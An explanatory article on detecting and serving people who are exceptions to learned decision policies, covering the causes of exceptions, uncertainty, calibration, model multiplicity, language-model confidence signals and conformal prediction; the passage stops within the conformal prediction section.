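# Detecting and serving people who are exceptions to a learned policy

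## What an exception to a learned policy is

Banks, courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and employers use computer models to help them make decisions about people. A lender's model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and a court's risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Such a model is the core of a learned policy, a decision rule fitted to past data that turns facts about a person into a decision or a recommendation. The model may be a statistical formula with a dozen inputs or a large language model that processes a whole application. We call the person the decision directly affects the decision subject.

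A learned policy can be accurate for most people but unsuitable for a particular person. Cen and Raghavan (2022) call that person an exception in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They argue that a decision maker should not presume that a rule suits someone just because it is accurate overall. The greater the harm a decision would inflict, the more care the decision maker should first take to rule out that the person is an exception. They propose this as a legal right, but most of their argument is about how exceptions arise and what to weigh, which matters to a designer whatever the law requires.

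### Exceptions, errors, outliers and minorities

An error is a prediction that does not match the outcome, so identifying one requires observing the outcome, which is often impossible. If a defendant stays in jail, nobody can observe whether she would have come to court, but we can still ask whether the policy was fit to judge her. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that flips a coin for each sentencing decision. The rule is unfit even for the defendants for whom the coin is correct. Conversely, a policy that people apply with all due care will still make some errors. The distinction between error and unfitness matters for measurement because a lender's records show which borrowers defaulted but not how refused applicants would have done, so wrongly refused people never enter the observed error rate.

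Exceptions also differ from statistical outliers, which are cases with low probability in a dataset. *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen, 2022), an earlier draft, treats outliers as a common form of one of four causes of exceptions. An applicant with fifty times the median income is an outlier, but the decision is probably easy. If an applicant's file looks ordinary but omits the one fact that matters, the applicant is an exception, and a search for unusual files will not find them.

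Being an exception is different from belonging to a minority group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups. The study also found many gaps in accuracy between groups, but a policy that performs equally well for every group can still fail particular people within each one.

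### Why averages leave exceptions unseen

Training starts from a family of candidate models, a set of past cases, and a loss, which is a number saying how bad each wrong prediction is. In the most common method, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set it out, the computer picks the candidate h with the smallest average loss over the N past cases:

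R(h) = (1/N) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(x_N), y_N)]

Here xᵢ stands for the recorded facts about person i, yᵢ for that person's outcome, and ℓ for the loss. In a file of 10,000 patients, one patient with a rare condition has a weight of 1/10,000 in the average loss. If a change to the model would correct her prediction but make two others wrong, the average loss rises and training discards the change.

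Testing has the same problem, because accuracy, precision and recall are also averages. Two models can both be 95% accurate even if one spreads its errors across the whole population and the other fails the same 5% of people every time.

Averages are sometimes the right thing to look at. Cen notes that people are often content with them when a decision repeats or the stakes are low. A bank that makes 10,000 loans will get results close to the average, but each applicant gets only one answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about diagnosis, where a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case.

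### When many institutions use the same policy

Loan officers and judges generalise too, and they make mistakes. Cen and Raghavan argue that a learned policy differs because it repeats the same mistakes. Human decision-makers err in different ways, so a résumé that one employer dislikes may appeal to the next. If many welfare agencies use one fraud model that wrongly marks a few people as high-risk, every agency turns down the same people. Later models train on the records of those who received benefits, so the data never include the evidence from refused applicants that would correct the mistake. Such sharing is common because, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out, few institutions can afford to build their own system.

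Average error does not measure this harm. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) gives the example of three companies and ten excellent candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, each company has an error rate of 20% and those two people get no offers. If each company wrongly rejects a different pair, the error rates are the same but every candidate gets an offer.

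The same researchers checked how often commercial systems from different vendors fail together, using eleven datasets of speech, faces and written reviews. On one speech dataset, all three systems failed on 12.9% of the items, compared with about 2.7% if they had failed independently at their individual error rates. When one vendor's system improved, items that both other systems got wrong made up only about 10% of its corrections, although they made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. These percentages come from recognition tasks, so they do not carry over to decisions about benefits or bail, but the pattern does seem to extend to hiring with language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got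 no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently at random.

A person who is rejected everywhere may be an exception to the learned policy or may be a poor fit for the job. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, help to distinguish these cases. They gave ten language models simulated choices between two applicants and counted a person as excluded when at least nine models favoured the other applicant. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, and most of the rise probably came from better agreement about qualifications. But the rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. Qualifications cannot explain this gap, because the experimenters changed only names and graduation dates.

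Raghavan himself has since disputed how much follows from this. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) observe that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, a shared algorithm leaves exactly as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would. If firms hire in turn from one ranking, the runner-up at the first firm is the top candidate at the next. Hedden and Raghavan find no good reason to expect a shared algorithm to make exclusion worse overall. They grant that the answer changes if every institution accepts anyone above a fixed score, though they consider that unrealistic for jobs. Bail and many welfare benefits work much more like this, since approving one person does not use up another's place. The worry about repeated harm is therefore strongest in those settings and weaker in hiring.

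### Four causes, and what repairs them

Cen and Raghavan list four causes of exceptions. Only one is underrepresentation in the training data, so designers cannot predict every exception by looking for underrepresented people. Chen and colleagues offer a way to match causes with remedies. They split a model's expected error into bias (the model family cannot express the right pattern), variance (the result depends too much on which cases were in the training sample) and noise (the recorded variables do not fully determine the outcome). A more flexible model reduces bias and more cases reduce variance, but only new variables reduce noise.

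Sampling bias means that one type of person appears too rarely in the data, as when a medical condition occurs only once in a dataset drawn from the general population. The proper repair is to collect more such cases. Reweighting makes the rare record count for more during training, which can keep the average from obscuring it, but the evidence still comes from one patient. When Chen and colleagues predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, going from 1,000 to 10,000 training cases cut the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners by 40%. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

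Limited model capacity means the model is too simple for the pattern. If the true relation between an input and the outcome is a curve and the model can only fit a straight line, the line will fit part of the range and miss people elsewhere. Retraining with a more flexible model fixes this, but flexible models need more data. Where data is sparse, the new model may give these people unstable predictions instead.

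Distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied the training data and the population to which the policy is now applied. Every British defendant would be an exception to a model trained on American criminal cases. Retraining on British records would help once those records exist, and reweighting the training data can help if only the mix of people has changed. But some outcomes take years to appear, and until they do, the policy is used to decide cases in a population on which nobody has been able to test it.

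Partial observability is the hardest of the four. Two types of people look the same in the recorded facts, and the policy treats the rarer type as if it were the more common one. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate major and grades, and so rejects people from other subjects who have learned the field at work. Suppose that of every 100 applicants with the same major and grades, 90 would struggle and 10, the ones with work experience, would do well. Rejecting all of them produces 10 errors and admitting all of them produces 90, so training favors rejection. More records with the same two columns would only confirm that choice. Reweighting could push the rule towards admission, but it would then also admit the 90 who would struggle. Adding a column for work experience would separate the two types.

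Adding features fixes partial observability only if someone can collect the missing fact in a standard form for everyone, including people in past cases. Many relevant facts are too specific to one person for that, such as an illness during the term when a student's grades fell. Other relevant facts do not exist yet at the time of the decision.

### Individualization, uncertainty and harm

Cen and Raghavan propose three considerations for judging whether a policy is fit for one person. One is individualization, the degree to which the policy takes that person's own circumstances into account. A lending model that uses age, address and occupation is more individualized than one that uses only age and address. Learned policies can usually individualize only so far because their inputs are fixed in advance, whereas a judge who hears that a defendant cares for a sick parent can take that into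 account. A language model can accept such a fact as text, but it may not give the fact the right weight.

Uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty results from limited data, features or modelling, and more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with all the information available at decision time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of someone who knows no Swahili. She may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as she is about the toss of a coin, but only her uncertainty about the word can be removed, by consulting a dictionary. They also show that a single probability doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Heads gets a probability of 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin one knows nothing about. A score of 50% for a loan applicant could likewise reflect either kind of uncertainty.

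Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on how the problem is set up. Cen and Raghavan count a forecast made without today's temperature as epistemically uncertain, since anyone could look at a thermometer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold the list of features fixed, so whatever a missing feature would have explained counts as aleatoric until someone adds it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) documents that researchers have also given each term several incompatible formal meanings. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a learner with two hypotheses left, one giving an event probability zero and the other giving it probability one. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many remain. A designer who buys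 a tool that reports "epistemic uncertainty" has to find out which of these it computes. In practice, how to handle a person's case depends on whether anyone could obtain the missing information before the decision is due.

More individualization does not always reduce uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan give a medical example in which a data scientist has a model that compares each patient with similar past patients by age, height and weight, and adds the patient's height and weight for every earlier year of life. The description is now far more personal, but far fewer past patients match it. If each new yes-or-no feature splits the pool in half, ten of them reduce 10,000 comparable patients to about ten. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, states that extra features lower aleatoric uncertainty on average and typically raise epistemic uncertainty. In particular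 cases, even aleatoric uncertainty can grow. The paper's example is a property whose basic features put the chance of a sale near zero. That prediction is confident because the basic features omit what makes this property different. It is a Park Avenue penthouse, and adding that fact moves the chance towards a half.

Some uncertainty remains no matter what information one adds. For example, a student's performance in college depends on tutoring, friends and part-time work that come after the admissions decision.

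The more harm a decision could do, the less of this uncertainty is tolerable. The decision maker considers how much damage each possible decision could do, then whether individualization and certainty are high enough to justify the damaging one. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a prediction that used every fact available at birth could still fall far short of justifying the confinement. A decision with trivial consequences needs only a cursory look. *Outliers Exist*, a workshop abstract of the same framework, adds that none of the three considerations (individualization, certainty and harm) overrides the others. The framework gives no scale for harm and no formula for weighing harm against certainty, so a designer has to choose both.

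### Detecting a possible exception without knowing the right answer

One objection to looking for exceptions is that a decision maker who could identify them would correct the rule for those people, and they would no longer be exceptions. Cen and Raghavan accept this premise and add that someone who knew all the exceptions in advance would know the correct decisions and would not need a model. Institutions do write exceptions into rules when they can describe them. According to a review on Jotwell, the sociologists Kiviat, Greene and Yoon found tenant-screening systems whose own rules treat some people as special.

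The objection does not account for the fact that people can know a policy is unreliable for a certain kind of case without knowing the right decision in any of those cases. Suppose a policy approves or rejects 10,000 applicants, and its designers can sort the applicants into three bands by how far to trust the prediction. Human reviewers could decide any of the cases instead.

| Band | Applicants | Model is right | Model errors | Reviewers' error rate | Errors if reviewers decide all |
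|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 97% | 210 | 5% | 350 |
| B | 2,000 | 85% | 300 | 12% | 240 |
| C | 1,000 | 60% | 400 | 25% | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 90.9% | 910 | 8.4% | 840 |

Each error costs 1,000 dollars and each review costs 100 dollars. This institution, unlike a real one, has the correct answer for every applicant, which makes it possible to count the errors.

Band C contains a tenth of the applicants and 44% of the model's errors. Its members are much more likely than other applicants to be exceptions, but reversing every decision in the band would turn 400 errors into 600, because the model is still right more often than wrong. The model's recommendations in this band deserve little trust, which is a reason to look further, and reviewers who do so reduce the errors to 250. Band A still holds 210 people whom the model gets wrong while appearing reliable, but handing the whole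 band to reviewers would raise that number to 350.

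## Estimating how far to trust the prediction for one person

To sort applicants into bands like those in the table above, a designer needs a confidence estimate, a number indicating how far to trust the prediction for one person. The easiest to obtain is the model's own probability. Other estimates come from the spread of predictions across several models, the person's distance to the training cases, and checking whether an equally accurate model would have decided differently. These estimates detect different causes of exceptions, but all of them can miss an applicant whose file omits the decisive fact.

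### The model's own probability

Most models that answer yes or no first compute a probability and then compare it with a threshold. A lender's model might put an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.83 and approve everyone above 0.7. The probability is a good guide only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the applicants given 80%, 80% repay. For a prediction ŷ with confidence c and a true outcome y, perfect calibration means

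P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p, for every value of p

Nobody can check this for one person, who either repays or does not, so auditors check it for groups. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The auditor sorts n past cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (|B|/n) × |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|

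Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, while another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A model can rank people well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.117 for a credit-risk model, above the limit of 0.05 set in the paper's own evaluation protocol. Lenders use the probability to price loans and to choose the risk band that a loan officer sees, so they need accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking of applicants.

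Designers can often repair calibration after training. In Platt scaling, they convert each confidence score to log-odds, multiply by a number A, add a number B, and convert back to a probability. They choose A and B to fit held-out cases with known outcomes. *ConfTriage* (2026) does this with a language model's assessments of lung nodules before sending some of the cases to a specialist model. The correction works only if the held-out cases resemble the people whom the policy will judge, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. As long as A is positive, the correction doesn't change how people rank by confidence.

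The ranking is what matters for finding exceptions. If the policy in the table above attached a confidence of 90.9% to every prediction, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell band C from band A. A second quantity, called resolution, captures the difference:

Resolution = sum over bins of (|B|/n) × (accuracy in B − overall accuracy)²

If everyone is given a confidence of 90.9%, resolution is zero. If the three bands are given 97%, 85% and 60% instead, resolution is about 0.013, and calibration is still perfect. Researchers also use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one.

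A model can score well on all these measures and still be wrong about people whose decisive facts are missing from the data. In the admissions example, a calibrated model predicts failure with 90% confidence for everyone with the same major and grades. That figure is right for the group, but it is also the prediction for the exceptions, who would succeed.

### Near one half or unstable

A probability near one half is different from an unstable prediction and calls for a different response, although people often read it as a sign that the model is unreliable for that person. Suppose a lender trains 100 models on slightly different samples of its records and approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5.

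| Applicant | Probabilities from the 100 models | Average | Models that approve | Variance within models | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All give 0.52 | 0.52 | 100 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Ben | 50 give 0.92, 50 give 0.12 | 0.52 | 50 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Cara | 50 give 0.55, 50 give 0.49 | 0.52 | 50 | 0.249 | 0.001 |

The variance within models is the average of p × (1 − p) over the models' probabilities p. The variance between models measures how far those probabilities are from their average. The two add up to about 0.25 for each applicant, so the average probability does not distinguish the three applicants.

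Ana's outcome is close to a coin toss given what the lender has recorded about her, but all 100 models would approve her, so the decision is stable. More records with the same columns would probably not change much, but a new fact about her might.

Ben's case is the reverse. Each model's prediction looks confident on its own, but the models disagree, so the decision depends on which one the lender happened to install. A lender with only one model would see 0.92 or 0.12 and have no reason to hesitate. More training cases like Ben's could bring the models into agreement.

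The models nearly agree about Cara's risk, but the threshold falls between their estimates, so the votes split. A designer who keeps only the votes cannot distinguish Cara from Ben. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) object that many existing measures count disagreements between final labels and discard the probabilities behind them.

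An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. With neural networks, a common method is to train the same network several times from different random starting values and average the predicted probabilities. How much the networks disagree about a person is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it reflects what the training process left undetermined. Training many large networks takes a lot of computation, but two small ensembles built the same way, with five models each, can still give different predictions for the same person.

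Banerjee and colleagues therefore combine the ensemble's margin with a measure of how much each model's prediction varies when they slightly alter the numerical representation of the case. The margin grows as the ensemble's average probability moves away from one half. In experiments with language models adapted to text tasks and tabular data, they sent cases with low combined scores to a simulated expert. An ensemble let far fewer wrong predictions go unchecked than a single model checked in the same way, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert.

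### Distance from the training data

Some models produce their most extreme probabilities where they have the least evidence. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, multiplies each recorded fact about a person by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability. The further the sum is from the decision boundary, the closer the probability is to 0 or 1, even if no past case resembled this person. A model fitted to borrowers aged 25 to 60 can therefore give an 85-year-old a probability of 0.99. An ensemble of such models may not reveal the problem, because they all use the same formula and may extrapolate in the same direction.

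A designer can check directly whether a person is unlike the training cases by measuring her distance from them. One simple method is to put all inputs on comparable scales, find the ten training cases nearest to the person, and average their distances from her. The designer then computes the same figure for each training case. If the new person's figure is higher than 99% of those, the policy has little evidence about people like her. For text or images, designers usually measure distance between the numerical representations that a neural network computes internally.

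A person's distance from the training cases is a suitable signal for exceptions that result from sampling bias or distribution shift. Measuring it requires no outcome data, so a designer can use it on the first day in a new population. But it finds outliers, who are not always exceptions, and it misses exceptions whose files look ordinary. It also depends on the choice of inputs, because a rare value in a column unrelated to repayment increases the distance just as one in a relevant column does.

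### Agreement among equally good models

Training rarely produces one best model. Changing the random starting values or leaving out some of the records gives another model that is about as accurate overall but decides some cases differently. Researchers call this disagreement between models predictive multiplicity. The decisions for the people affected depend on arbitrary details of how the model was trained.

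*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure this for each person. The measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models trained by the same process on different samples classify that person the same way. An institution usually has only one dataset, so it imitates fresh samples by bootstrapping, which means drawing cases at random from its training data and allowing repeats. It draws B samples this way, trains a model on each, and has every model classify the person.

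Say B₀ models answer no and B₁ answer yes. The B models form B(B − 1)/2 different pairs, and in B₀ × B₁ of these the two models disagree. Self-consistency is the share of pairs that agree:

Self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models and a vote of 76 to 25, this is 1 − (2 × 76 × 25)/(101 × 100) = 1 − 3,800/10,100, or about 0.62. This is lower than the majority's share of the vote, about 0.75, because it measures how often pairs of models agree. A unanimous vote gives 1, and the closest possible vote, 51 to 50, gives just under 0.5.

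Cooper and colleagues let an ensemble decide a case by majority vote only if self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum, and otherwise it abstains. They used 0.75 in their illustrations but noted that the right minimum depends on the task. With 101 models, a minimum of 0.75 requires at least 87 votes on one side, since a vote of 87 to 14 gives a self-consistency of 0.759 and a vote of 86 to 15 gives 0.745.

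They tested this on COMPAS, a much-studied dataset of American defendants that records whether each was later arrested again. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary. Error rates were still fairly similar on average across the racial groups compared, so a conventional fairness check would not have revealed the problem.

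Predictions were steadier on Old Adult, a census dataset often used to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. Most people in it had a self-consistency above 0.9, though predictions were less stable for men than for women. The error rate was close to 40% for cases on which the ensemble abstained and 8% for those it decided, compared with an average of 17% for single models that decided every case. The models were therefore often wrong about people with low self-consistency, although, as in band C, most predictions for them were still correct.

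The same researchers also tested a version in which each of the 101 voters was itself an average of many models. Averaging made the voters more alike, so the ensemble abstained less often, but the error rate among decided cases on Old Adult rose to 14%. Some people whose predictions had been unstable now received a decision because their votes were more uniform, even though the models had no new information about them.

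Unlike calibration, self-consistency does not require outcomes, so a lender can compute it even for refused applicants. However, it does not directly measure accuracy, and training 101 models may be feasible for a credit score but not for a large neural network.

### How common unstable predictions are

Later studies have found anything from almost no instability to a great deal. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. Each set of 50 differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The models disagreed on 1.2% of the images in the most stable combination, for classifying blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, for detecting cancer in breast ultrasounds.

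The difference probably has much to do with the amount of data and the difficulty of the task. The blood-cell models had almost 12,000 training images and were about 99% accurate, while the ultrasound models had 546 and were less than 90% accurate. With only 156 ultrasound images for testing, models with the same design differed in accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, but statistical tests could not establish that any was better than the others. A hospital that picked the top-scoring model would be relying largely on luck.

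Larger networks gave more stable predictions when they were also more accurate, even though flexible models generally vary more with their training sample. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by about ten percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, stability hardly changed. They also found that an ensemble of five models that abstained unless all five agreed was usually enough to improve both accuracy and stability.

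Models can also agree far more than theory requires. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Singh and Castillo collected records of about 17,500 releases and built 78 simple scoring systems with nearly equal error on the training data. For a randomly chosen person released in 2019, two of these systems gave the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

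They compared this with a worst case. If r of K models are wrong about someone, then r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about her. Total disagreement is greatest when errors fall as evenly as possible across people, and least when the models all fail on the same people. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ the fractional part of μ. Average self-consistency cannot fall below

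1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / (K(K − 1)/2)

For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, μ is 27.3 and the minimum is about 0.54. That error rate is realistic here, since the scoring systems the search started from were wrong about 35% of the people released in 2019. The observed agreement of 91% is much closer to unanimity than to this minimum, even though the 78 models gave quite different weights to the same facts. The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were near the threshold, as Cara's was.

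Singh and Castillo suggest that their added requirements kept the models alike. They included only models in which a worse record could never lower the risk score and error rates were similar across groups. Earlier studies had usually required only that the models be similarly accurate.

The studies also differed in what they varied. Cooper and colleagues changed the training sample, Lockfisch and colleagues changed the random starting values, and Singh and Castillo searched for different scoring rules with nearly equal error. A designer should therefore measure instability in their own system instead of using a figure from another, and report what varied between the models.

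When models disagree about a person, an alternative to abstaining is to use the lowest risk score that any of them assigns. Singh and Castillo tested this on prisoners with 78 models, so that someone was classified as a likely reoffender only if every model agreed. On the 2019 releases, this method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the scoring systems from which the search started. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, down from 43.0%, but it missed 31.1% of those who did, up from 17.0%. They argue that this is acceptable because the person whom the decision would punish should get the benefit of the doubt. A hospital screening for cancer would instead want to flag a patient if any model did.

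### Models that agree and are all wrong

High agreement among models is only limited evidence that a prediction is correct. The 78 Catalan models agree so often because their errors largely overlap. They disagree about 30% of people. If they are wrong about half the time on those people, that would account for about 15 points of their 35% error rate, and the other 20 points would come from people about whom every model is wrong. By this rough calculation, the models could make more errors when they all agree than when they disagree.

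Lockfisch and colleagues found that their ensembles became more stable but still unanimously misclassified some chest X-rays. Switching to a larger network turned some of these errors into disagreements, which made them detectable, but others remained unanimous.

The cause is often something that all the models share. If the outcomes in the training data are systematically wrong, each model learns the same distortion. In the admissions example, every resample of past applicants lacks a column for work experience, so every model would reject the same promising people.

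### Confidence estimates for language models

Confidence is harder to estimate when a language model decides cases or advises the person who does. The model produces text, and institutions often use it only through a vendor's interface, so they cannot train 101 versions of it. Three common ways to get a confidence estimate are to read the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, to ask the model to state its confidence, and to give it the same case repeatedly and count how often its answers agree.

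**Token probabilities.** A language model generates text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the permitted answers are "approve" and "refuse", the designer reads their probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), such probabilities are well calibrated for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but most deployed models do not expose them.

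Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average AUROC was 0.757 with the prompt that had produced the answer, but 0.568, only a little better than chance, with the bare question. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so it did worse than token probability with the original prompt and better with the bare question. A designer should record the probability in the same run that produces the decision.

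**Stated confidence.** Asking for a confidence rating between 0 and 100 takes little compute and works with any model, but the rating is a poor indicator of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then showed them their own answers and had them choose whether to commit to each one or abstain. In the four models that answered without a reasoning stage, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, and this pattern also held in four reasoning models.

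A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. The three measures barely correlated. Of 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in 27% of those cases the model passed when an error would lose points. Platt scaling can do little with scores that are nearly all the same.

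Missing information is a common cause of exceptions, so it matters whether a model's stated confidence falls when something is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 multiple-choice medical questions by replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time. Average stated confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.86 for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.69 for GPT-5. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.8 on 43% of the questions, and GPT-5 did so on 19%.

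The test only partly represents an incomplete file, because each question still included all the medical facts and lacked only the right answer. A model could therefore reasonably treat the new option as false. But the questions closely resemble the case of a person whose circumstances fit none of the boxes on a form, and most of the models chose one of the wrong answers that remained.

A language model's stated confidence is even harder to interpret when the model works as an agent, gathering documents and using software over many steps. Lin and colleagues tested runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared in the later steps.

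**Agreement across repeated samples.** The designer runs the same case, say, ten times with the model's usual randomness on and records the share of runs that give the most common answer. Ghosh and colleagues compared this share with stated confidence and with a probe, a small classifier they trained on the model's internal activations. The table gives their results for 842 questions that had all three signals.

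| Signal | Access needed | Model runs per case | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | About 1 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Internal probe | Model's internals | About 1 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Agreement across samples | Text only | 10 | 0.070 | 0.064 |

Agreement had the highest calibration error, but it is better than stated confidence for choosing whose case deserves another look because it had twice the resolution. A buyer who compared only calibration errors would choose stated confidence, which had the lowest error because, after correction, it stayed close to the overall success rate of 28% for almost everyone.

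Repeated runs also reveal decisions that are close to random. *Thought Branches* (2025) gave a model hiring prompts containing a candidate's name and résumé, and ran each prompt 100 times. For eight of the prompts, the decision to interview varied between runs, and the answer was yes in 46% of runs on average. An employer who ran one of these prompts once would get a yes or no without seeing that variation.

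Sampling a model repeatedly on identical text doesn't show whether its decision depends on how someone writes, so a designer who wants to know that has to test paraphrases. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of models that choose remedies for consumer complaints, also varied the wording of the complaint and the order of the options. Graded scores changed less than final labels did, but using them barely reduced how often decisions about money disagreed. Averaging over three writing styles cut the instability of the scores by about a fifth, but cut disagreement in decisions about money by less than one percentage point.

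Research on language models often uses "self-consistency" to mean agreement across repeated samples, which differs from the quantity Cooper and colleagues defined. The samples all come from one trained model, so they show how much its answers vary but not what a model with different training would have decided. Consistent answers can also be poorly calibrated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested small models on estimates of risk, and one model scored 0.96 for consistency but 0.18 for calibration.

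Language models can also repeat the same error in every sample, like the unanimous X-ray mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes an experiment that drew fifteen answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. This measure detected errors well when the wrong answers varied (AUROC 0.88), but was slightly worse than chance when all fifteen answers were the same wrong one (AUROC 0.46). The paper also describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the very hard science questions for which more than 80% of its answers agreed. The paper's own finding is that reasoning before answering makes wrong answers more consistent.

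These experiments mostly used question sets with known answers, and none used the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems that judge people. The closest evidence for such judgments is *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which had two models estimate probabilities for 31 tabular datasets. The estimates were poorly calibrated, but those near 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate, so the estimates could still help decide when the model should abstain.

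Checking with a second vendor's model offers only partial protection against confident errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit in which such errors recurred across providers, and the commercial recognition systems described earlier also failed on the same items.

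## What can and cannot be guaranteed for one person

None of the confidence estimates described so far comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one to any model by replacing the single predicted outcome with a prediction set, a set of possible outcomes built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The share of sets that contain the true outcome is the set coverage. The guarantee holds on average over people, and statisticians have proved that extending it to each individual requires assumptions about the population.

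### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's probabilities of repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting. The lender wants sets of possible outcomes that contain the true one at least 90% of the time, so the tolerated miss rate, α, is 10%. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. The lender sets aside some past borrowers whom the model did not train on, here n = 20. They form the calibration set.
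2. It gives each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If a borrower repaid late and the model had given that a probability of 0.29, the score is 0.71.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, so it takes the 19th. If the three highest scores are 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.80.
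4. For a new applicant, it works out the score that each possible outcome would have and keeps every outcome with a score of 0.80 or less. These are the outcomes with a probability of at least 0.20.

| Applicant | On time | Late | Default | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | On time |
| Eli | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | On time, late |
| Femi | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | On time, default |

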